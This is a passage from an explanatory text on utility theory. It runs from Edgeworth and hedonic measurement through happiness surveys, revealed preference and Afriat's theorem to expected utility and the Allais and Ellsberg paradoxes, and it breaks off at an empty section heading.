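In the same example, two incomes of 56.25 would give a total utility of exactly 15, so equalising incomes raises total utility if it destroys less than 10 per cent of the combined income. Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson turned that percentage into an index of inequality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* observes that calling this an ethical index is misleading when the underlying rule simply adds up utilities. Under such a rule, inequality is not bad in itself, and equal incomes are better only because of how quickly marginal utility falls, which is an empirical matter. If utility were the logarithm of income, the acceptable loss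 in this example would be 20 per cent instead of 10.

Edgeworth doubted that people have the same utility function. He thought that some classes of people get more pleasure from the same means, through imagination and sympathy for instance, and tire less from the same work. Suppose the richer person's utility is twice the square root of income and the poorer person's is the square root. Then incomes of 100 and 25 give a total utility of 20 + 5 = 25, while equal incomes give only about 23.7. Equal incomes would maximize the total if both people had the same square-root function, but here the best division of 125 gives the richer person four times as much.

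Edgeworth granted that some of his applications assumed differences in capacity that had not been established. This is a serious weakness, since anyone who wants to defend a privileged class can assume that its members have finer feelings. But no one had shown by measurement that capacities were equal either. Differences in need are a more ordinary reason for treating people differently. If the poorer person must spend 20 on medicine before her income does her any other good, the best division gives her 72.5 and the other person 52.5.

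Edgeworth also had a more modest use for the sum. When a single union faces a single employer, competition does not determine the wage. Neither side can improve on any of a range of settlements unless the other loses, and self-interest gives them no agreed way to choose among these. He suggested that an arbitrator pick the settlement with the greatest total utility.

### Why economists gave up measuring pleasure

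Nobody built an instrument that could measure Edgeworth's units, and economists gradually realised that they could explain purchases without measuring pleasure. If a buyer's utility numbers are all positive, squaring them keeps her options in the same order and multiplies both marginal utilities by 2u, where u is her original utility. Their ratio doesn't change, so the buyer's rule and the solution to the diamond puzzle still hold. Economists therefore can't tell from her purchases whether the original numbers or the squared ones measure her pleasure.

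If each person's utility is the square root of their income, total utility is higher when incomes are equal. Squaring those utilities keeps each person's options in the same order but makes utility equal to income, so the total is 125 whether two people have 100 and 25 or 62.5 each, and the argument for equal incomes fails. The order of the options is therefore enough to predict what people buy, but not to defend redistribution by adding up utilities. In the 1930s, Robbins objected that no observation could establish how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Economists who agreed with him had little reason left to keep pleasure in the theory.

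### Experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later revived Bentham's idea. He distinguished decision utility, which an observer infers from choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain a person feels from moment to moment. He measured an episode by the area under the curve of those momentary feelings, much as Jevons had proposed. Unlike Jevons, Kahneman asked people to report their feelings while they had them, so he could check whether their choices followed those feelings.

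In an experiment that Kahneman and three colleagues published in 1993, 32 volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14 degrees Celsius. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then added 30 more as the water slowly warmed to 15 degrees, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, so it was worse by Bentham's sum.

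Kahneman's explanation was that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. He and the physician Donald Redelmeier found the same pattern in 154 patients undergoing colonoscopy. The procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length was barely related to how bad the patients later judged them to be.

These results are evidence against Jevons's claim that a choice shows where a person expects the greatest balance of pleasure, unless that expectation can be badly wrong about something she felt a few minutes earlier. They do not show that total felt pain is the right standard. Someone might reasonably accept another half-minute of discomfort for a better memory that she will have for years. The volunteers in the cold-water study probably weren't making that trade. They tended to remember the long trial as the less uncomfortable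 one, so they seem to have made a mistake.

### Happiness surveys

Recording feelings by the minute is expensive, so most research relies on surveys that ask people how happy or satisfied they are, often on a scale from 0 to 10. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported a puzzle in survey data that became known as the Easterlin paradox. Within a country, richer people are happier on average than poorer ones, but average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen between 1946 and 1970, although incomes had grown a great deal.

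One possible explanation of the Easterlin paradox is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so a general rise in income leaves everyone's relative position unchanged. Another is that people adapt to what they have. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the paradox in 2008. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied and that satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with about the same gain in satisfaction. Easterlin replied that long-run trends within countries still show little connection between the two. Both findings could be true, since one compares different countries at one time and the other follows each country over many years.

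The evidence for adaptation is weaker than its reputation suggests. A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners, 22 other people and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The accident victims were clearly less happy than the others, although people often cite the study as proof that we get used to anything. In 2020, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found in much larger Swedish samples that big lottery prizes still raised life satisfaction more than ten years later.

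The answers are also hard to interpret. Suppose a woman rates her life at 7, moves to a much better flat and a year later says 7 again. She may have adapted and feel no better than before, or she may feel better but have raised her standard for an 8. These cases have opposite implications for a government deciding whether to build better flats, but it can't distinguish them from her ratings alone.

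Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a related objection in 2019. Suppose everyone in one town answers 2 on a three-point scale, while in another town half answer 1 and half answer 3. The average answer is 2 in both towns. But if the three answers stand for 1, 2 and 10 units of happiness, the divided town is happier, with an average of 5.5 against 2. If they stand for 1, 9 and 10, the uniform town is happier, with 9 against 5.5. Bond and Lang argued that changing the units assigned to each answer in this way could reverse many of the best-known results in the field.

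Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied that some of the reversals would require people to use the scale in very strange ways, with a step near the top representing many times as much happiness as a step near the bottom. This is a good defence of large and consistent findings, such as the harm done by unemployment, but a weaker defence of small differences. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues have tried to measure scale use directly. They ask people to rate things that are the same for everyone, such as the darkness of a circle on a screen, and then adjust their happiness ratings for differences in how they use the scale. The correction works only if people rate their happiness in the same way they rate these other things.

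### The experience machine

Even a perfect measure of pleasure would not show whether pleasure is all people want. In 1974 Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She could choose the programme in advance, but once inside she would not know she was there. Nozick asked whether we should plug in for life. He thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely to have the experience of it.

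If people want only pleasure, and the machine offers more of it than ordinary life, then they should want to plug in. A considered refusal is therefore direct evidence against psychological hedonism. It is weaker evidence against ethical hedonism, since a hedonist can say that people who refuse are mistaken about what is good for them. Moving from "most people would refuse" to "the life in the machine is worse" requires the further premise that what people want on reflection is a guide to what is good for them.

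Hedonists have also questioned whether people refuse the experience machine because they value something besides pleasure. People may fear that the machine will break down, or may simply prefer the life they know. To test the second explanation, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in 2010, asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. When he gave no details of their real life, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he told them that they were prisoners in a high-security jail, 87 per cent chose to stay.

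Attachment to familiar circumstances therefore seems to explain part of the reluctance to plug in, and how pleasant the alternative would be clearly matters too. But 54 per cent of the students in the version without details chose to leave a life they knew, even though nobody had told them the other life would be more pleasant. Some may have hoped it would be, while others presumably wanted their lives to be real, much as Ben wants the children on his route to breathe cleaner air and would not be satisfied with a machine that made him believe they did.

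## Utility as a ranking of choices

An indifference curve joins all the combinations of two goods that a person likes equally well. Edgeworth introduced such curves in 1881 and derived them from quantities of pleasure. In his *Manual of Political Economy* (1906), the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto started instead from the curves themselves, which an experimenter could in principle trace by asking a person which swaps would leave her no better and no worse off. He then gave each curve a number, and any numbers would do as long as a preferred curve got a higher one.

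In 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen rebuilt demand theory on this basis, and most economists followed them. In the philosopher of economics Wade Hands's simplified history, psychology entered consumer theory in 1871 and began to leave around 1935.

### Demand without quantities of pleasure

Suppose a shopper ranks weekly bundles of x loaves of bread and y pints of milk by the product xy. Two loaves and six pints score 12, and so do four loaves and three pints, so both bundles lie on the same indifference curve. Her marginal rate of substitution is the rate at which she would give up milk for a little more bread, which here is y/x pints per loaf. If bread costs £2, milk costs £1 and she has £12 to spend, she buys three loaves and six pints. At that point she would give up milk for bread at a rate of two pints per loaf, which equals the ratio of their prices.

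Squaring a buyer's utility numbers leaves the ratio of her marginal utilities unchanged, and so does any other change that keeps the order. If V = F(U), where F is an increasing function, then

V₁ / V₂ = F′(U)U₁ / F′(U)U₂ = U₁ / U₂

where the subscripts mark the marginal utility of each good. The three formulas below therefore describe the same shopper.

| Utility function | Marginal utility of bread as she gets more | What she buys |
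|---|---|---|
| xy | stays the same | 3 loaves, 6 pints |
| x²y² | rises | 3 loaves, 6 pints |
| log x + log y | falls | 3 loaves, 6 pints |

Jevons considered falling marginal utility a law, but an economist who knows only a shopper's ranking can't tell whether hers falls. Hicks and Allen replaced his law with an assumption that depends only on the ranking. As a person moves along an indifference curve towards more bread and less milk, she will give up less and less milk for another loaf. This shopper's rate is 3 pints per loaf when she has two loaves and six pints, and 0.75 pints per loaf when she has four loaves and three pints. Any utility formula that preserves her ranking gives the same rates.

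The new theory also gave a fuller account of what happens when a price rises. Suppose bread goes up to £8 and the shopper cuts back from 3 loaves a week to 0.75. If someone raised her budget to £24, she could get back to her old indifference curve by buying 1.5 loaves and 12 pints of milk. So the drop from 3 loaves to 1.5 comes from bread becoming more expensive relative to milk, and the drop from 1.5 to 0.75 comes from her being poorer. The first effect can never make a person buy more bread, but the second can if bread is something people eat more of when they are poor. A consistent ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that demand falls when the price rises, although it nearly always does.

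### What a consistent ranking requires

If the list of options is finite, completeness and transitivity are enough to construct a utility function. Each option's score can be the number of options on the list, itself included, that the person does not prefer to it. Preferred options get higher scores, and options she is indifferent between get equal ones. An infinite range of bundles needs a further condition, continuity, which roughly means that a tiny change in a bundle never causes a jump in the ranking. A ranking that compares lives by their higher pleasures first, and uses lower pleasures only to break ties, violates continuity.

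Completeness is a demanding assumption. With a hundred options, a person must have a view about each of 4,950 pairs, including those she has never thought about. Indifference counts as a view, but being unable to compare two options does not. Suppose a graduate cannot decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra £500 on the lawyer's salary should make her choose law. If she is still torn, she probably has no ranking of the two careers. An observer who sees her toss a coin cannot tell whether she is indifferent or unable to compare them, and some theories of choice under risk drop completeness for this reason.

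The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money. Suppose a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap a stamp for one he prefers. He starts with C, pays to get B, pays again to get A and pays once more to get C back. He is three pence poorer and has the stamp he started with. The argument is persuasive if the collector considers each trade separately, but one who foresaw the whole sequence might refuse the first trade.

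Indifference poses a less obvious problem for transitivity. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce imagined a row of coffee cups, each with about a hundredth of a gram more sugar than the last. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and doesn't care which of them she gets. Transitivity then implies that she doesn't care whether she gets the first cup or the last, even though the first is bitter and the last is syrupy. She has made no mistake, and nobody can easily exploit her. An economist who insists on transitivity here is assuming that she can taste smaller differences than she really can.

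### Reading preferences from purchases

Pareto, Hicks and Allen still started from a ranking in the buyer's mind. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from what she buys instead. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that earlier theories took preference as basic and derived choice from it, whereas revealed preference theory takes choice as basic and uses the ranking only to represent it formally. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces Samuelson's motive to a widespread belief that nobody could measure utility, which left economics on weak empirical foundations.

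If a buyer chooses bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, economists say she has revealed a preference for A over B. Samuelson's weak axiom is that she must not also reveal a preference for B over A. So if she ever buys B, A must cost more than she is spending at the time.

Suppose a buyer chooses between bundles of two goods, where (1,2) means one unit of the first good and two of the second. When the prices are £1 and £2, she buys (1,2), which costs 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = £5, although (2,1) would have cost £4. Later the prices are £2 and £1, and she buys (2,1) for £5, although (1,2) would have cost £4. Each time she rejects a cheaper bundle that she chooses on the other occasion, so she violates the weak axiom.

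No utility function on which more is better can fit these two purchases. On the first occasion £5 would also have bought (3,1), which is (2,1) plus one unit. If she chose the best bundle she could afford, (1,2) is at least as good as (3,1) and therefore better than (2,1). On the second occasion £5 would also have bought (1,3), so by the same reasoning (2,1) is better than (1,2), which contradicts the first conclusion.

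That doesn't make her irrational. Both times she bought more of whichever good was more expensive, so she may take a high price as a sign of quality. Her tastes may also have changed in between, or she may have been shopping for somebody else the second time, and two purchases are too few to show which explanation is right.

With three or more goods, a buyer can obey the weak axiom and still have no consistent ranking. Suppose she has £2 to spend each day for three days.

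| Day | Price of a pie | Price of a bun | Price of a tart | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | £3 | a pie |
| Tuesday | £3 | £2 | £1 | a bun |
| Wednesday | £1 | £3 | £2 | a tart |

A shopper might reveal a preference for the pie over the bun on Monday, the bun over the tart on Tuesday, and the tart over the pie on Wednesday. No two of these preferences conflict, because she buys the less preferred item of a pair only when she can't afford the other. But the three together form a circle. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, published in 1950, excludes circles of any length. He showed that Samuelson's approach had lacked only this condition. As Beck explains, the theory that begins with choices and the theory that begins with a ranking now had the same implications for demand.

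Samuelson wanted to do without utility, but Houthakker showed that a buyer whose choices satisfy the strong axiom of revealed preference behaves exactly as if she were maximising it.

### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker's result concerned a buyer's choices at all possible prices, which nobody ever observes. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dealt with a finite list of purchases. Let xₜ be the bundle a person buys at prices pₜ, and let pₜ·xₛ be what bundle xₛ would have cost at those prices. Afriat proved that the purchases fit some utility function on which more is better exactly when one can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair s and t,

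uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ)

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle and λₜ is the value of an extra pound to the buyer on that occasion. If xₛ would have cost £2 more than the bundle she bought, it can be better by at most the value of £2. If it would have cost £1 less, it must be worse by at least the value of £1, or she would have bought it and spent the change.

The buyer of (1,2) and (2,1) fails this test. Each time, the bundle she bought cost £1 more than the other, so u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Together these give u₁ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible if both λs are positive.

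An equivalent test, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, checks for circles as Houthakker's does but allows the buyer to be indifferent between bundles. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B, the axiom requires that the buyer never choose B when A is strictly cheaper.

Suppose a second buyer takes (3,1) at prices of £1 and £2, and (1,3) at prices of £2 and £1. Each bundle costs £5 when he buys it and would have cost £7 on the other occasion. With both λs set to 1, Afriat's condition holds as long as the bundles' utilities differ by no more than 2. He passes the test, so some ranking fits his choices, but an economist can't tell from them whether he prefers the first bundle, prefers the second or is indifferent.

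Afriat also found that if any utility function of this kind fits a finite set of purchases, one with Hicks and Allen's curves fits too. An economist therefore cannot refute their assumption about the marginal rate of substitution with a finite record of purchases.

Crawford and De Rock (2013) survey how economists have applied these tests to real data. Nearly everybody makes some inconsistent choices, so economists often measure how far someone is from consistency. Afriat suggested measuring how much of each budget one would have to ignore for the contradictions to disappear. For the buyer who violated the weak axiom, the rejected bundle cost £4 out of £5, so the index is 0.8, and she could in a sense have wasted up to 20 per cent of her money. In 2014, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues reported an average index of about 0.88 for more than a thousand Dutch adults, who divided money between two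 risky assets. The more consistent adults tended to be wealthier, even after allowing for income and education. Other researchers have given the same kind of test to schoolchildren and, more recently, to language models.

But a good score can be uninformative. If a family's income doubles every year while prices hardly move, each year it can afford every bundle it bought before, but it could not have afforded the new bundle in any earlier year. Every revealed preference is then for a later bundle over an earlier one, so no circle can form. The family would pass even if it picked its groceries at random. Economists therefore compare a person's score with the scores that random choices on the same budgets would produce.

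### What a choice leaves open

Beck distinguishes this successful research programme from two philosophical claims that economists have attached to it. One is that choices are the only evidence economics should use. The other is that a preference is just a pattern of choices, so "she prefers tea to coffee" means only that she takes tea when she could have coffee. An economist can use Afriat's theorem without accepting either claim.

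Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, argued that economists found the axioms plausible because they thought of people as having preferences and acting on them, not because they had tested the axioms. The weak axiom covers infinitely many combinations of prices and income. Nobody has observed more than a tiny fraction of these, and a buyer's tastes may change before an observer can collect many more. If Sen was right, economists' confidence in the axioms came from the psychology that the theory was supposed to replace.

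Sen also thought that people sometimes follow rules that don't express their preferences. Two prisoners may each want only the shortest sentence for themselves, and each would go free sooner by confessing. If both stay silent because they think it wrong to inform on a partner, an observer might conclude that each cares how long the other spends in jail, even if neither does. Sen later developed this into an account of commitment. He thought economists exaggerated how hard it is to learn what people want by asking them, and overlooked how much guesswork goes into inferring it from what they do.

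The most direct objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a thirsty man drinks a glass of poison that he takes for water, leaving a glass of juice on the table. He preferred water to juice and was wrong about what was in the glass. An economist who inferred from his choice that he prefers poison to juice would wrongly expect him to take the poison again once it was labelled. A second man, who wants to die and knows that the glass contains poison, would also drink it. Because the same observed choice fits both men, an observer has to know something about what a man believes to work out what he prefers.

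Because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, Hausman (2011) argues in *Revealed-Preference Theory* that economists cannot define preferences by choices. In his view, economists already treat preferences as states of mind that lead to choices only together with beliefs, so he objects to how some of them describe their work, not to the economics itself. His account seems right about much of modern economics. Models of insurance or investment contain one function for what people want and another for how likely they think each outcome is, and the first would be redundant if it already recorded their choices.

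Defenders of revealed preference reply that the economist has only misdescribed the options. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists have to know something about what people believe, but only to say what those people are choosing between. The man chose "what he took to be water", and he will go on choosing that. Preference itself can then remain a pattern in behaviour. According to Beck, Thoma would include a believed feature in an option's description whenever the person would choose differently if she thought the option lacked it.

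Beck answers that this still relies on preferences under another name. The man also believes that the glass is round, and we leave that out of the description because he doesn't care about its shape. The features that would change his choice are the ones his preferences respond to. Beck is right that an economist needs to find these features, but his reply doesn't quite prove that they are states of mind. Thoma can say that they are themselves facts about what the man would do. But then the preference depends on many choices he will never face, and a record of what he has bought can no longer serve as the evidence for it.

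An older complaint is that a preference defined as a choice can't explain the choice. "She took the tea because she preferred it" would mean only that she took the tea because she took it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation doesn't have to name a cause. It can show that many separate facts follow one pattern, as a single ranking does for years of shopping. This defence is reasonable for an economist who wants to summarise demand, but it is less help to one who wants to know what the tea drinker would choose if she changed jobs, because her old pattern may depend on something the new job alters.

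### Choices that depend on the menu

In the 1990s, Sen used the example of a polite dinner guest to show that a sensible person can violate the usual conditions of consistency. One of these conditions is that an option someone chooses from a long list must also be her choice from any shorter list that still contains it. The guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl, but if the other apple had been removed first, she would have taken nothing, because it is impolite to take the last one.

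The obvious fix is to treat "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" as different options. But drawing this distinction requires knowing about table manners, and an observer who recorded only apples would miss it. The fix also raises Broome's question of which differences may be used to tell options apart.

A menu can also change what people believe. In a 1957 example from Luce and Howard Raiffa, a man in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon when the waiter offers salmon or steak. The waiter comes back to say that there are also snails and frogs' legs, and the man changes his order to steak. He dislikes snails, but he has learned from the added dishes that the kitchen is probably good enough to trust with a steak.

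Other people seem to be misled by the set of options they are offered. The psychologist Dan Ariely showed students three subscriptions to *The Economist*: online for $59, print for $125, or both for $125. Of 100 students, 84 chose both, 16 chose online only, and nobody chose print only. When he offered another group the same choice without the print-only option, 68 chose online only and 32 chose both.

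If one person made both sets of choices, the switch would break the same condition as the dinner guest's choices. Yet most of us would say that the guest is being considerate, the diner is drawing a sensible inference, and the subscriber has probably let a worthless option influence her. The record of choices has the same form in all three cases, so we can distinguish them only by what we know about manners, restaurants and people.

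### Economics without minds

The best-known modern defence of using only choices is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), first circulated in 2005. They were responding to neuroeconomists, who hoped to test economic theories with brain scans, and to psychologists who wanted to judge policies by how happy they made people. In a passage Hausman quotes, they wrote that in the standard approach "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous".

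Suppose a brain scan inspires a new theory of saving. They argue that if the theory predicts different saving from what economists expected, economists can test it by watching how people save, without the scan. If it predicts the same saving as the old theory, then in their view it adds nothing, because the content of an economic theory is what it implies about choices. They didn't object to economists getting ideas from psychology, but they did object to using psychological findings to test economic models.

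The second half of the dilemma is weaker. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Dietrich and List add that sciences keep finding new kinds of evidence, and they see no reason why economics should be an exception. But they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists shouldn't try to reduce decisions to processes in the brain. In their view, one can describe a mind without knowing much about neurons.

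Schipper (2009) makes a more internal criticism, arguing that standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices can reveal, and that economists already use other evidence to fill the gap.

The economist Noah Smith gives a practical example in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (Noahpinion, 2015). Share prices swing more than a simple theory would predict, perhaps because investors' willingness to take risks varies over time, or because they have mistaken expectations about future profits. Both explanations can fit the same prices, so prices alone can't distinguish them. Surveys of what investors expect might, and if the answers also helped to predict next year's prices, even an economist who cared only about market behaviour would have reason to use them. That defeats the claim that evidence other than choices is irrelevant in principle. Smith conceded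 that neuroscience had contributed little by 2015, and that Gul and Pesendorfer had been right about how hard it is to draw conclusions about markets from studies of the brain.

Gul and Pesendorfer held that economists should take people's preferences as given and use them to assess institutions. They called recommending that people change their preferences, or that somebody intervene on their behalf, "a form of social activism". Noahpinion replies that every standard of welfare is a moral opinion, including theirs, since economists can't determine from data on choices whether to add up people's utilities or look only at the worst off. Dietrich and List describe Gul and Pesendorfer as accepting only a very thin standard, on which one arrangement improves on another if it moves somebody up her own revealed ranking and nobody down theirs. That standard doesn't require adding up utilities, so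 the reply only partly applies.

But the thin standard still assumes that a person is better off with what she would choose. The man who drank the poison was not, and presumably neither is a diner who, through some odd habit, always orders the dish he likes least. The diner's choices are consistent, so a utility function fits them, but it ranks the dishes he likes less above the ones he likes more. An economist who used that ranking to make decisions for him would make him worse off.

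Even economists who want to judge welfare by choices have to decide which choices to count. Douglas Bernheim has proposed a standard based directly on choices, without guessing at the objectives behind them. In the version he developed with Antonio Rangel, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. The standard does not rank taking the apple against leaving it for the dinner guest, who sometimes does each, which seems fair. But it would rank poison above juice for a man who had made the same mistake every time. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to set aside choices that people made while misunderstanding their options, which requires finding out what the man thought was in the glass.

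## Expected utility and what its axioms leave open

Knowing how a person ranks prizes isn't enough to predict how she will choose between gambles on them. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of prizes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average utility, 3 compared with 2.5. But if the numbers record only a ranking, the best prize could just as well have a utility of 10, which would raise the second average to 5. Averaging makes sense only with cardinal utility, where the differences between the numbers are meaningful.

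The idea of averaging utilities is much older than the ordinal theory. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, traces it to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 tried to solve a puzzle about a coin game that pays £2 if the first head comes on the first toss, £4 if it comes on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds £1 to the average winnings, so the average is infinite, yet nobody would pay much to play. Bernoulli answered that an extra pound matters less to people the more money they have. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm, the game is worth the same as £4 for certain.

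Bernoulli assumed that satisfaction comes in amounts that can be averaged. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern started instead from preferences between gambles and derived numerical utilities from them.

### The theorem and its scale

Their theorem has four axioms. Completeness and transitivity now apply to gambles as well as to certain outcomes. Continuity means that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B. Independence means that whatever two gambles have in common should make no difference to her choice between them. If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability and otherwise C to one that gives B with the same probability and otherwise C.

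Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign a utility u to each outcome so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility,

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on.

Suppose Dora likes an evening at the opera better than the cinema, and the cinema better than staying at home. We can set the utility of the opera at 1 and of home at 0, then offer her the cinema for certain or a gamble between the other two. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives a 70 per cent chance of the opera, the cinema has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. If she likes a pub quiz as much as a 40 per cent chance of the opera and otherwise staying at home, the quiz has a utility of 0.4. We can then predict a choice she hasn't been offered. An even chance of the cinema or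 the quiz has an expected utility of 0.55, so she should prefer it to an even chance of the opera or home, which has 0.5.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, because we chose 0 and 1 arbitrarily. If we had given home 10 and the opera 110, the cinema would have scored 80, and every prediction would have been the same. On either scale, the step from home to the cinema is 7/3 the size of the step from the cinema to the opera. But we cannot meaningfully call the cinema 70 per cent as good as the opera, because on the second scale the figure would be 73 per cent. We also cannot compare Dora's utilities with those of a neighbour who gives the same answers, since he may find all three evenings dreary. Harsanyi therefore needed further assumptions when he used the theorem to add up different people's utilities.

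We also can't tell from Dora's 0.7 whether she likes the cinema nearly as much as the opera or hates taking chances with her evenings. This is one reason Arrow and Broome doubted that such numbers measure a person's good.

### Probabilities from choices

Dora knew the odds, but people usually have to judge for themselves how likely things are. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer those judgements from choices. Someone who would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on a coin landing heads, for the same prize, presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique probability for every event, along with utilities for the outcomes. This partly answers the objection that choices reveal nothing about preferences unless we already know the chooser's beliefs, because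 Savage derived both from the same choices.

His method works only if the prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. If the prize is an umbrella, she may bet on rain even if she thinks it unlikely. To fix this, an economist can treat "an umbrella in the rain" as a separate outcome. But Savage's proof also requires her to have preferences about acts that give any outcome in any circumstances, including an umbrella in the rain on a dry day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a rival theory by Richard Jeffrey avoids these impossible acts, but the same preferences can then fit two sets of beliefs that disagree about which event is more likely. So an observer has to know something about what a person cares about before inferring her beliefs from her bets.

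### Reason and ultimate ends

Dora's numbers, like Ana's, only summarise how she ranks her options, so the theorem doesn't imply that she goes to the opera to get utility. The theorem doesn't rule out any goal either. A person who wants to end a famine and a person who wants to start one can both satisfy the axioms and so have utility functions.

The axioms restrict how people trade one goal against another. Someone who would not accept any chance of killing an innocent person, however small the chance and however large the benefit, violates continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a difficulty for this person: very many acts carry some tiny chance of killing somebody. If she ranks acts by that chance first, it will settle nearly everything she does, including whether to drive to the shops. Still, many people think that some things should have absolute priority, which the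 continuity axiom rules out.

The theory doesn't restrict what goals a person may have, which fits a view that David Hume defended in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that reason can show people that a desire rests on a false belief or that they have chosen poor means, but it can't set their ultimate ends. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". The theorem doesn't prove Hume right. Von Neumann and Morgenstern left out the content of ends because they didn't need it, and they didn't show that reason can't judge it.

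In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will hurt just as much as on any other day and that he will hate it when it comes. At any given moment his ranking can satisfy all four axioms, but his preference still seems irrational. Parfit concluded that some preferences are irrational because of what they are preferences for.

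A follower of Hume can reply that the man is inconsistent over time. On Monday he won't pay a penny to move the operation to Wednesday, and on Tuesday he would pay £100 to escape it. But the axioms concern preferences at one time, and people may change their minds. The reply also seems to miss what is wrong with the man's preference. If he signed a contract on Monday that stopped him from backing out, he could no longer waste money by changing his mind, but his preference would be just as senseless. The follower of Hume can still insist that the man is only very strange, but it is then hard to explain why indifference to Tuesdays looks like a mistake when indifference to opera doesn't.

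### Allais and Ellsberg

The French economist Maurice Allais published a challenge to the independence axiom in 1953. In the version below, someone draws one of 100 tickets. People choose between P and Q, and then between R and S.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Q | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| R | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| S | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

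Many people prefer Q to P, because they don't want to risk ending up with nothing when they could have $2,400 for certain. They also prefer R to S, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. No utility function fits both choices. The preference for Q over P requires

0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0)

and the preference for R over S requires the opposite. In each pair the last column is the same for both lotteries. If we cover it up, P is identical to R and Q to S.

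Savage himself made these choices when Allais put a similar problem to him. He then laid out the tickets in a table like this one, decided he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers. Defenders of the common choices reply that getting nothing is worse for someone who has turned down a guaranteed $2,400. If "nothing, when I could have been sure of $2,400" is a different outcome from "nothing", the choices no longer violate independence. Broome's question about which differences a person may reasonably care about therefore applies to gambles too.

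The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the outcomes the same and changes the theory. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she gives each person a risk function, which describes how far that person will trade the chance of something good against the risk of something bad. Getting nothing is equally bad in P and in R, but a cautious person can give the extra 1 per cent chance of it more weight in P, where she would otherwise be certain of getting something. Buchak's theory seems a better account of someone who expects no regret and just wants to be safe.

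Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem concerns probabilities that people don't know. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". On Savage's theory, the first choice implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. Savage's method therefore can't assign them consistent probabilities.

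These people seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. Red wins with probability 1/3 and "black or yellow" with probability 2/3, while the chances of winning the other bets are unknown. Both choices fit the rule of picking the option with the highest expected utility in the worst case. At worst, black has no chance of winning, so the rule favors red, which has a 1/3 chance. "Red or yellow" has a 1/3 chance at worst, so the rule favors "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance. This is probably too cautious as a general rule, since it ignores how well an option might turn out, but it shows that Ellsberg's choosers can be following a policy.

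### Paying for inconsistency

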